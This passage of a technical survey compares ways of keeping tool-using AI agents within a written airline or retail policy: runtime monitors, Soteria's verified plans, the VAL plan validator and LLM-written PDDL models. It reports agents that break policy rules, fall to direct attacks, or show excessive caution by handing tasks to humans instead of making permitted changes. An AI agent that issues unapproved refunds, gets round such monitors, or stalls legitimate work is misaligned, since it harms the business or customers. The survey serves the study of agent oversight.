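Hints leave the correction to the model. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a permitted call close to the rejected one and proves that the policy allows it. If the refund limit is 42 dollars and the agent proposes 50, the program could suggest 42. It found a repair for 88 of 252 recorded denials caused by an argument's value, typically in two milliseconds. Someone still has to specify which changes preserve what the customer wanted, since 42 dollars may not be an acceptable refund for a claim of 50. The program isn't yet part of the live monitor.

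Sometimes an agent has no permitted way to complete a task after an action is blocked. For example, no hint can help it issue a refund if the monitor never lets it write to the payment system. On a second benchmark, DTap, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

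A monitor may also act too late. *NOMOS* (2026) found that checks compiled from a written policy improved success on airline tasks but had mixed results on retail tasks. The shop allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer update the delivery address, with or without a monitor. The monitor blocks the address change, but the mistake was the earlier item change, which broke no rule. The agent would have had to look ahead to avoid it.

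### Checking a plan before the first call

Soteria, which He and colleagues built, has a language model write a complete plan and verifies it before any tool runs. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph of states connected by transitions. A transition can make one tool call and may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the agent can take that transition. Guards let the plan branch on results that are unknown when the model writes it, such as the age of a booking.

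Suppose the airline allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking, but only after the agent has checked that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights. A model might write this plan for B17:

| State | Known on arrival | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | The booking is B17 | `get_booking(B17)` | Check age |
| Check age | The booking's details | `hours_since(booking time)` | Decide |
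| Decide | The details and `hours` | none | Cancel if `hours <= 24`, otherwise Refuse |
| Cancel | The details, and `hours <= 24` | `cancel(B17)` | Done |
| Refuse | The details, and `hours > 24` | none | end |

Soteria works out the second column itself. It starts with what is known at one state, adds the guard on the transition, then adds whatever the tool's postcondition promises about the result:

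Σ(s′) = δ(Σ(s) ∧ g)

Here Σ(s) is what is known at state s, g is the guard, and δ adds the effect of the tool call. If two transitions lead to the same state, Soteria joins their descriptions with "or", because the agent may have taken either one.

It then generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be true if the plan is correct, and passes them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier. They cover three properties:

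1. **Every tool call satisfies its precondition P.** Dafny must prove that Σ(s) ∧ g implies P.
2. **The plan can't get stuck.** Every state must be reachable, and Σ(s) must imply that at least one outgoing guard is true. "At most 24" and "more than 24" cover every possible age. Had the model written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have no next state.
3. **Every path to an end state satisfies the policy.** For this, Soteria keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path, with their order, arguments and results.

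The plan for B17 fails the third test. The policy rule is

for every `cancel` call c, there is a `no_flown` call f such that f comes before c, f is about the same booking, and f returned true

On the path to Done, the log contains one cancellation and no calls to `no_flown`, so no suitable f exists and Dafny reports an error. The path to Refuse satisfies the rule because it contains no cancellation. Soteria reports the failed rule to the model and prompts it for a new plan. B17 is still unchanged.

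A correct plan calls `no_flown(B17)` after the look-up and continues only if the result is true. A plan that calls the tool but ignores the result would fail again, because Dafny also checks the case where the result is false.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. Each has a contract and has already passed verification. A larger plan can use a sub-plan as if it were a single tool, and Dafny doesn't need to check the sub-plan's steps again. In tests on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan within eight retries in 65 of 68 attempts with sub-plans, and in 38 of 60 without them.

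The proofs assume that the tools satisfy their contracts, and they cover only plans without loops, not the agent that carries them out. If the model never produces a fully verified plan, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the unproven rules.

### How the plan guides recovery

Because the agent may depart from the plan, Soteria also has a monitor that checks each proposed call against the trace. If the agent looks up B17 and tries to cancel it straight away, the monitor blocks the call and reports that `no_flown` has to come first.

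The agent also has a worklist, a flowchart of the plan's remaining steps that gets shorter as results arrive. The worklist shows the missing check, the steps that follow it, and what to do if the customer has already flown. In that case, the agent recovers successfully by following the plan and telling the customer that it can't cancel the booking.

The agent doesn't have to follow the worklist. If the customer also asks about another booking, the agent can look it up, because this breaks no rule. Soteria's strict mode allows only the calls in the plan, so it would block the extra look-up.

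If a tool returns a result that violates its postcondition, Soteria stops the run, because its proofs relied on that postcondition. For refunds, this is much safer than ToolGate's approach of moving on to another tool.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, Agent Behavioral Contracts and NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges every call. These are the safe success rates on the customer-service tasks, in per cent:

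| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, best baseline | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no guard | Retail, best baseline | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 36.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |

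Soteria had the highest safe success and 100% conformance in every column, although He and colleagues corrected some of the rules while auditing the results.

For three of the four models, the agent with no guard was the best retail baseline. With Opus, the three baseline guards reduced safe success from 46.5% to between 29.8% and 38.6%, while conformance stayed at about 87% or 88%. Each agent had only one attempt per task, but this is the best evidence in these studies that a guard without a plan can make an agent complete fewer tasks.

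Better recovery can't explain most of Soteria's 44-point lead with Opus. The unguarded agent completed 53.5% of the retail tasks but lost seven points to violations, so making all its successes safe would have recovered only those seven points. Its main problem was excessive caution. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human instead. With Soteria, it always went ahead with the change because the plan specified which one to make and when.

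The baseline also looks low. Sankar and colleagues' much smaller Qwen model, with nine billion parameters, completed 84.9% of τ²-bench tasks without a guard. The two studies used different mixtures of tasks and different simulated customers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But He and colleagues ran their models with low reasoning effort where that setting was available, and a plan may help less at higher effort.

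Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec was smaller in a repeated experiment. He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight to save money. Safe success averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria's conformance was still 100%, compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

To see which parts of Soteria matter, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives completed tasks, safe success and conformance, in per cent:

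| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54 / 44 / 74 | 58 / 32 / 54 |
| With verification | 56 / 46 / 80 | 56 / 32 / 56 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 54 / 50 / 80 | 62 / 38 / 58 |
| With the monitor as well | 60 / 60 / 100 | 62 / 62 / 100 |

Verification alone raised safe success by two points for GPT-5.4-mini and not at all for Gemini. Almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification once it had sub-plans, yet a fifth of its runs still broke a rule, so the agent must often have departed from a correct plan. The monitor prevented such violations. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks with or without the monitor, but its safe success rose from 38% to 62% with it. Blocking forbidden calls therefore didn't reduce the number of completed tasks when the agent had a plan to return to.

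The experiment did not test the monitor without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which used a translation of the same rules but let some violations through. It is therefore unclear how much of the recovery was due to the plan and how much to the monitor's explanation of what was missing.

### Fewer completed tasks on Toolathlon

On Toolathlon, Soteria made some agents safer at the expense of completed work. The figures are again percentages:

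| Model | Completed, no guard | Safe success, no guard | Completed and safe, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard, five of them safely. With Soteria it completed eight, all safely. Haiku completed seven without a guard, two of them safely, and four with Soteria. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter. One rule requires the agent to list a directory before writing a file, and another requires it to read the file back afterwards. A file may be fine even if the agent never reads it back, but an unapproved refund loses the airline money.

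The read-back rule is an obligation, so a monitor can't enforce it by blocking a call. Soteria instead requires that every path to a successful end state include the read-back, and checks again when the agent finishes.

Planning makes conversations more expensive, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. A Toolathlon task consists of one request and needs only one plan. The table gives the average cost per task in US dollars, without a guard and then with Soteria:

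| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.031 / 0.125 | 0.036 / 0.154 | 0.045 / 0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.020 / 0.134 | 0.031 / 0.132 | 0.212 / 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.076 / 0.132 | 0.074 / 0.195 | 0.341 / 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.318 / 0.796 | 0.370 / 0.640 | 0.972 / 0.431 |

Soteria made customer-service tasks 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive, but it reduced the cost of Toolathlon tasks for every model. The cost per safely completed task is a fairer comparison for an airline that has to redo or reverse the rest. With Opus, adding Soteria lowered that cost from about 80 cents to 71 for retail tasks, but raised it from about 61 cents to 90 for airline tasks.

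## Is a symbolic planner still needed if language models can plan?

In Soteria, a language model writes the plan and a symbolic program only checks it, whereas a classical planner is a symbolic program that finds the plan. A symbolic system can also report a plan's errors to the model so that the model can repair them. Better models may make one of these jobs unnecessary without affecting the others.

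### Three jobs on one refund

Take the airline's action model again, with its three actions `cancel`, `approve` and `refund`. A PDDL problem file adds the particular case:

```
(:objects B17 - booking)
(:init (active B17) (payment-held B17))
(:goal (refunded B17))
```

From the action model and this file, a planner finds the plan `cancel`, `approve`, `refund`.

Suppose a language model proposes to cancel B17 and refund it straight away. VAL, the standard validator for PDDL plans, can check this plan without any search. Howey, Long and Fox, who describe it in *VAL* (2004), first built it to check several thousand plans from a planning competition. VAL tests the first action's preconditions in the initial state. If they hold, it removes the facts the action deletes, adds the facts the action adds, and goes on to the next action.

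| Step | State before the step | Preconditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel(B17)` | active, payment-held | active: true | B17 is now cancelled |
| `refund(B17)` | cancelled, payment-held | cancelled: true; approved: false; payment-held: true | plan fails |

VAL reports that step 2 failed because `(approved B17)` was false. A plan is executable if each action's preconditions hold when it is due to run, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. The plan `cancel`, `approve` is executable, but VAL would reject it because the customer never gets the money.

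Checking a plan is far easier than finding one. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions, but the plan validator VAL only has to check the 20 steps of the sequence it receives.

The third job is to turn the verdict into advice. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of feedback. The least helpful is "no, try again". A checker can also name one error, list all the errors, or suggest a change, such as putting `approve(B17)` between the two steps. VAL can give repair advice too, a feature Howey and colleagues added for a space operations project in which people wrote the plans.

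A validator can't prove that a problem has no solution, however many proposals it rejects. Suppose no supervisor is on duty, so the action model no longer includes `approve`. From the initial state the agent can only cancel B17, and after that it can do nothing. A planner that searches these two states proves that no plan leads to a refund. Without a complete plan, an agent may cancel the flight and then find that it can't refund the customer.

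### Why researchers didn't let models plan alone

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, gave the job of finding the plan to a classical planner. They had seen GPT-4 fail at simple tasks. Asked to rearrange five blocks, it put b3 on top of b5 and two moves later tried to put b2 there as well, although only one block fits on another. LLM+P divides the work differently:

1. A human expert supplies the action model, together with one example problem in English and its PDDL translation.
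2. The language model translates a new problem from English into a PDDL problem file.
3. Fast Downward, a classical planner, searches for a plan.
4. The language model translates the plan back into English.

Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The figures are percentages of tasks with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
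|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 30 | 90 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers (carrying objects) | 50 | 100 |
| Storage (moving crates) | 25 | 85 |
| Termes (building towers) | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15 | 90 |

Most of the remaining failures came from bad translations. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out how the tiles were connected, which made the problem unsolvable. Without the example translation, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain.

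Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. When the researchers gave the actions and objects in Blocksworld misleading names but kept the underlying problem the same, the best model they tested solved 4.3% of the tasks. They concluded that the models were retrieving plans that resembled the question. In a graph-colouring experiment, having GPT-4 criticise its own answers made the results worse, because the model failed to recognise correct answers it had already produced.

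They also thought that LLM+P underused the model by treating it as a translator. In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and critics test it. Hard critics, such as VAL, check correctness, while soft critics judge qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. The system returns a plan only if it passes every hard critic, and otherwise sends their feedback to the model. With VAL as the critic, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the version with misleading names.

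An LLM-Modulo system is sound if its hard critics are sound, however bad the model is. It isn't complete, because it can only return a plan that the model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues accepted this to avoid the planner's restrictions, since critics can test requirements that no planner can search over. They conceded that where a classical planner works, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient.

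One of their arguments was that a system that takes the same amount of time for each token, the unit of text a model produces, can't be doing principled reasoning. This argument is weaker against models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because they can try an approach, detect that it fails and go back, and can use more tokens on a harder problem.

### Frontier models against competition winners

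Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared language models with classical planners on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, some with hundreds of objects. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt without tools, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The classical planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. They had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

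To find out whether the models depended on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360:

| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
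| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best recent language models can plan. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as the strongest planner.

Its reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, for example identifying a box-pushing puzzle as Sokoban. Memory of similar tasks may have helped in those domains. But with random names, it solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition can't explain much of the result.

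The results differ widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. If the best of the three planners could be chosen in advance for each domain, they would solve 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini. Adding Gemini to the choice would raise the total to 282, more than either the model or the planners would solve alone.

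Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report an even larger lead for a model. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to collect blocks from many towers and stack them in a given order. It found optimal plans for tasks with over 100 target blocks, whereas LAMA ran into trouble at about 25, and a planner that guarantees optimal plans solved none of the tasks. But the planners had only 60 seconds per task. The main tasks also have a simple solution, whose length is

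C = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here n is the number of target blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, as does stacking each target after the first. With three targets under four, two and no blocks, C = 2 · 6 + 2 · 2 = 16. A short program could write these plans without searching, so the experiment shows that Gemini can find a good strategy and follow it for a long time, but not that it is better at search.

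The model is also unreliable. By Bohnet and colleagues' own figures, it solved about 58% of these tasks and only 21% optimally, although they write that its successful plans stayed exactly at the optimum. As the tasks got larger, it went through what they call a zone of instability, where it solved one task and failed the next. In this zone, a user can't tell from a task's size whether the plan is correct.

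On easier tasks, a planner may add nothing to a strong model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models that plan directly with a pipeline in which the models write PDDL for a classical planner. On PlanBench, an older set of planning tasks, the pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

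Other results depend more heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), the share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% to 40% as the researchers renamed more predicates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped much less in the competition domains, but it reasoned for longer when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

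### Planning while acting

An agent that cancels bookings receives its task in ordinary language and may act before it has a complete plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation using 50 tasks written in English, each backed by a hidden PDDL model. Ten of the tasks were deliberately unsolvable. Two of the five domains were new, one assigning traffic to servers and the other placing hospital patients in wards.

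In the offline version, the model returned a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. The researchers tried six prompting strategies, from a plain request to Tree of Thoughts, which has the model generate and score several partial plans. In the online version, an agent could inspect the current state or change it, one call at a time, and an action whose precondition was false ended the episode. The three agent architectures were ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, a version with a memory of lessons, and a version in which a second call to the same model reviewed each action. With four models, this made 1,200 offline and 600 online episodes. The figures are percentages of the 40 solvable tasks:

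| Model | Offline, plain request | Offline, best strategy | Online, best architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |

The choice of model affected success more than the choice of prompting strategy. Average offline success ranged from 17% to 61% across models and from 28% to 48% across strategies. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request without a clear gain. With only 40 tasks, none of the improvements from prompting was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

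All four models are old, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose ones without built-in reasoning because the prompting strategies were designed for such models. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence about the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested. The comparison between offline and online is more informative because it holds the model constant. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online need not be harder, because an agent can retrieve the whole task with four calls, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. The agents still did much worse online. Only 7.3% of their actions came after a new check of the state, and 84% of the failed online episodes on solvable tasks ended with a false precondition.

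The reviewing model didn't help, since it saw only the same history as the agent. With it, 66% of episodes had a false precondition, compared with 67% for ReAct, and it caused 15% of episodes to run out of calls. A program that tested each precondition would have caught all these errors before the action took effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents would then have recovered.

### Recognising that no plan exists

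The systems tended to attempt whatever they were asked to do. They recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and more than half of the offline successes came from a single task. Of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks, only one ended with a claim that no plan existed.

Newer models may be better at this, but success at finding plans isn't evidence of it. Corrêa and colleagues counted valid plans, so their totals don't measure whether a model can tell that there is none. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, give a reason to test the two separately. They put 1,040 questions about planning problems to small open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. The answers fitted a statistical model with two abilities better than one with a single ability:

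P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, each b is the question's difficulty for that ability, and σ turns the difference between θ and b into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.2, the chance of a correct answer is only 0.19.

The first ability is answering local questions, such as whether an action's preconditions hold and what state follows it. The second is answering questions about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could make a fact true. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but barely changed the second. An agent needs the second ability to know that a refund is impossible, because it has to rule out every sequence of actions that could lead to one.

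A classical planner can prove that no plan reaches the goal if the problem is small enough to search completely. If it runs out of time before finishing the search, a plan may still exist. In the refund model, the complete search covers only a handful of states, so the airline can run it before the agent cancels anything.

### What the symbolic program still adds

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without the plan validator VAL, a user would have no sure way to separate its valid plans from any faulty ones. All three classical planners failed more often, but a sound planner that fails returns no plan, which is safer than returning a plausible wrong one. The model's plans therefore still need checking, even though it solved more tasks than any of the three planners. A better model will need fewer corrections, but a high success rate doesn't show whether a particular plan,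 such as the one for B17, is correct.

The checker has to be correct as well. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL accepted some faulty plans and crashed on some correct ones. They wrote a formal definition of a valid plan and a new validator for part of PDDL, then used a theorem prover to prove that the validator implements the definition. The new validator runs about as fast as VAL. The definition is easier to inspect because it takes 50 lines, while VAL uses 224 lines of code for the same job.

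A validator also helps with audits. Anyone with the PDDL files can rerun the check, get the same result and see which facts were true before each step. A model's explanation of its plan is a poor substitute because, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note, it may not reflect how the model arrived at the plan.

When both can solve a task, a classical planner still needs far less computing power than a language model. The classical planners typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory just to run. An airline would save less by using a planner, because it already pays for a language model to talk to the customer, and that model can easily plan three steps. But the airline has to write an action model before it can use VAL, and running a planner on the same action model would cost almost nothing extra. The airline would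 then also get a proof when no refund is possible. Neither VAL nor the planner can determine whether the real supervisor will approve, so the airline would still need a monitor while the agent carries out the plan.

For the third job, feedback, recent systems put a planner and a validator inside a repair loop. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, which starts with a language model's draft of the PDDL files. In each round, a controller reads the errors from the planner and the validator, VAL, and picks one of 21 tools, most of which use a language model to repair the files or the plan. Mangannavar and colleagues replaced a large model as controller with a small one trained on runs that ended in a plan VAL accepted. The small controller solved at least as many tasks as GPT-5-mini did in the same role, and cut the cost of control from 18 cents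 to 0.4 cents per task.

The loop normally ends when VAL accepts the plan, but the repairs may have changed the problem VAL checks the plan against. One of the tools adds facts that seem to be missing from the initial state. If this tool treats a customer's false claim of approval as fact, as ToolGate might, and adds `(approved B17)`, the plan to cancel and refund without asking a supervisor becomes valid.

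## Can language models write the action models and rules correctly?

VAL checks a plan against whatever PDDL files it receives. If a language model wrote those files, the check is only as good as the model's formalisation, meaning its translation of the airline's policy from ordinary language into formal rules. Suppose the policy contains this sentence:

*Agents may refund cancelled and approved bookings.*

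The airline means bookings that are both cancelled and approved. But the sentence could also cover two groups, the cancelled bookings and the approved ones. A model that reads it this way would write the precondition of `refund` as follows:

```
(and (payment-held ?b)
     (or (cancelled ?b) (approved ?b)))
```

This translation parses, because the brackets match and the predicates exist. Starting from an active B17, a planner finds the plan `cancel`, `refund`, and VAL accepts it, even though no supervisor has approved the refund. The table compares this translation with three others.

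| Precondition of `refund`, besides `payment-held` | Parses? | Plan | Matches the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancelled` and `aproved` (misspelt) | no | none | no |
| `cancelled` and `signed-off`, which no action adds | yes | none | no |
| `cancelled` or `approved` | yes | `cancel`, `refund` | no |
| `cancelled` and `approved` | yes | `cancel`, `approve`, `refund` | yes |

A program can test whether a file parses (syntactic correctness) and whether its problem has a solution. Testing whether the file matches the airline's intended policy (semantic correctness) requires a correct version to compare it with, or a person who knows the policy.

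### Solvable and correct translations

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, built a benchmark with correct versions. Each model received an action model and an English description of a task, and had to write the problem file with its objects, initial state and goal. Since different files can describe the same task, the researchers needed a definition of equivalence. Two problem files for the same action model are equivalent if some one-to-one renaming f of the objects gives

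f(I₁) = I₂ and f(G₁) = G₂

where I is the initial state and G is the set of reachable states that satisfy the goal. To check this, a program draws each file as a graph that links facts to objects, adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. For example, the goals `(refunded B17)` and `(and (refunded B17) (approved B17))` are equivalent under the airline's intended rules, because B17 can't be refunded without approval.

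Of the files OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The best score was 34.2%, from Google's Gemma 2 27B after training on Planetarium's examples. Many errors came from models adding object types that the action model didn't contain, probably because they had seen other versions of these well-known puzzles. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types, so the low scores overstate how often the models misread the descriptions.

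Both models date from 2024, and their scores say little about current accuracy. The gap between solvable and correct files has outlasted them, though. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had GPT-4.1-mini write problem files and repair them up to twice. They accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the action model, produced a plan that VAL accepted, and satisfied a second call to the same model, acting as a critic. They then compared the files with the references. These are the percentages when the prompt included one worked example:

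| Problems | Accepted | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| AutoPlanBench, similar domains | 75.0 | 71.4 |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Problems with numbers or time | 73.3 | 6.7 |

The checks rejected many files that matched the reference (third row) and accepted many that didn't (last row). Some of the mismatched files in the last row may still be usable, because the comparison there was strict and a task can have more than one good encoding. Common faults included missing numerical values and no statement of what the plan should minimise. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

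The critic was the only check that compared the file with the English description, and it was unreliable. In a manual audit of 24 files, it agreed with the researchers on 13, accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. Rejecting a faithful file can introduce errors, because it prompts the model to change a correct file. In the three other AutoPlanBench domains, repair reduced the share of matching files from 71.7% to 65.0%.

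### Translating only the goal

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report much higher accuracy. They collected 90 goals from employees of their company, for video game testing and similar tasks. Most of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and hadn't seen the action models. Half of the goals couldn't be expressed with the available predicates and objects, and the correct answer for those was to say so. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got between 92% and 96% right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. The best and worst models differ by only three or four goals, which is too few to rank the six.

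The models in this study had much less to write than those in Planetarium. They received the action model and a list of objects, and the game provided the initial state, so they only had to translate the goal. Planetarium also supplied the action model, but its models had to write the initial state, where a single wrong fact made the whole answer wrong. Most of its block-stacking tasks contain more than 40 facts. A model that gets each of 40 facts right with probability 0.99, independently, writes a fully correct file only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). The game study also used newer models, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the task alone.

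An airline can set up its agent in the same way. Developers write the action model once, the booking database supplies the initial state, and the language model translates only the customer's goal.

The remaining errors in the game study were mostly false positives, where a model wrote PDDL for an inexpressible goal. Each model did this for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. Based on the published totals, each model translated at most two of the other 45 goals into well-formed PDDL with the wrong meaning. In the airline example, a false positive might occur when a customer asks for a refund "if the strike goes ahead". If the action model has no predicate for strikes, the language model should report this, but it might just write `(refunded B17)`. An earlier prompt produced many more false positives, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

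### Writing the whole action model

A company that has no action model needs the language model to invent the predicates, preconditions and effects as well. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, gave this job to an agent that works much like a coding agent. It receives a description of the setting and the task, along with the names of the actions and their essential parameters. It then writes and edits both PDDL files for up to 50 steps, choosing among three kinds of feedback:

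- VAL and the planner Fast Downward report syntax errors.
- Fast Downward looks for a plan and, if the problem is unsolvable, reports details such as which actions can never run.
- A plan critic, which is another call to a language model, compares the plan with the original description. It doesn't see the PDDL, so it can't simply adopt the agent's reading of the task.

The researchers ran the final plans in simulated environments that the agent had never seen. With the model DeepSeek v4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of 106 problems from four domains. The best earlier method for generating PDDL solved 45.3%, and the same model planning directly, without PDDL, solved 74.5%. The number of problems with each outcome shows what the plan critic contributed:

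| Outcome | PDDLCoder | Without the plan critic |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 0 | 3 |
| No plan found | 2 | 2 |
| Plan fails in the environment | 9 | 28 |
| Plan solves the task | 95 | 73 |

Without the critic, 28 problems ended with a plan that was valid under the PDDL but failed in the environment. In one domain, a robot arm moves rings between pegs, and the PDDL often left out the rule that the arm can't pick up a ring with another on top. The planner could then return plans that broke this rule. Success in this domain was 40% without the critic and 93% with it. Each configuration ran only once. The method also depends heavily on the language model. With Llama 4 Scout, it produced invalid syntax on 99 of the 106 problems and solved none.

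Laule and colleagues don't claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals, because their descriptions leave out the predicates and so allow more than one valid encoding. Also, running a plan tests only the rules that the plan uses. The environments enforce every real precondition, so they expose any forbidden move in a plan. If a test copy of the airline's payment system accepted unapproved refunds, it wouldn't expose a plan that issued one.

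*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-DMGR, which follows a more fixed procedure. It first extracts relations such as "robot, at, room" from the description and adds dictionary information about the words. It then writes one action at a time. A program checks the syntax, and a language model looks for inconsistencies, such as separate predicates `tile-clear` and `tile-free` for the same property. Finally, several planners try to solve one problem using the complete action model. If all of them fail, two language-model agents debate the cause and a third summarises their advice for the next attempt. Refinement stops once any planner finds a plan.

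Planners then solved 95% of new problems across ten domains using action models written by DeepSeek v4 Flash, and 93% using those written by GPT-5-mini. With action models written in a single attempt, they solved 53% and 71%, respectively. Barman, the cocktail-mixing domain, was by far the hardest at 47% and 33%, though every competing method scored zero there.

These percentages are the share of problems for which a planner found a plan using the generated model, so a model with missing preconditions would score at least as well as a correct one. The researchers therefore also measured how many of the original preconditions and effects LLM-DMGR had recovered. It recovered 97% to 99% on average, which is good evidence that it left out little. But this measure doesn't detect preconditions or effects that were wrongly added. If a generated `cancel` action also marked the booking as approved,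 planners would still succeed and the recovery score would stay the same.

Feedback from planners can also help to train a model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained models to write problem files for given action models in three stages:

1. The model learns from correct pairs of English descriptions and PDDL files.
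2. It learns to prefer a correct file to a deliberately damaged version that has no plan or a much worse one.
3. When it writes a new file, it gets error reports from a validator and a planner and can make up to five rounds of repairs.

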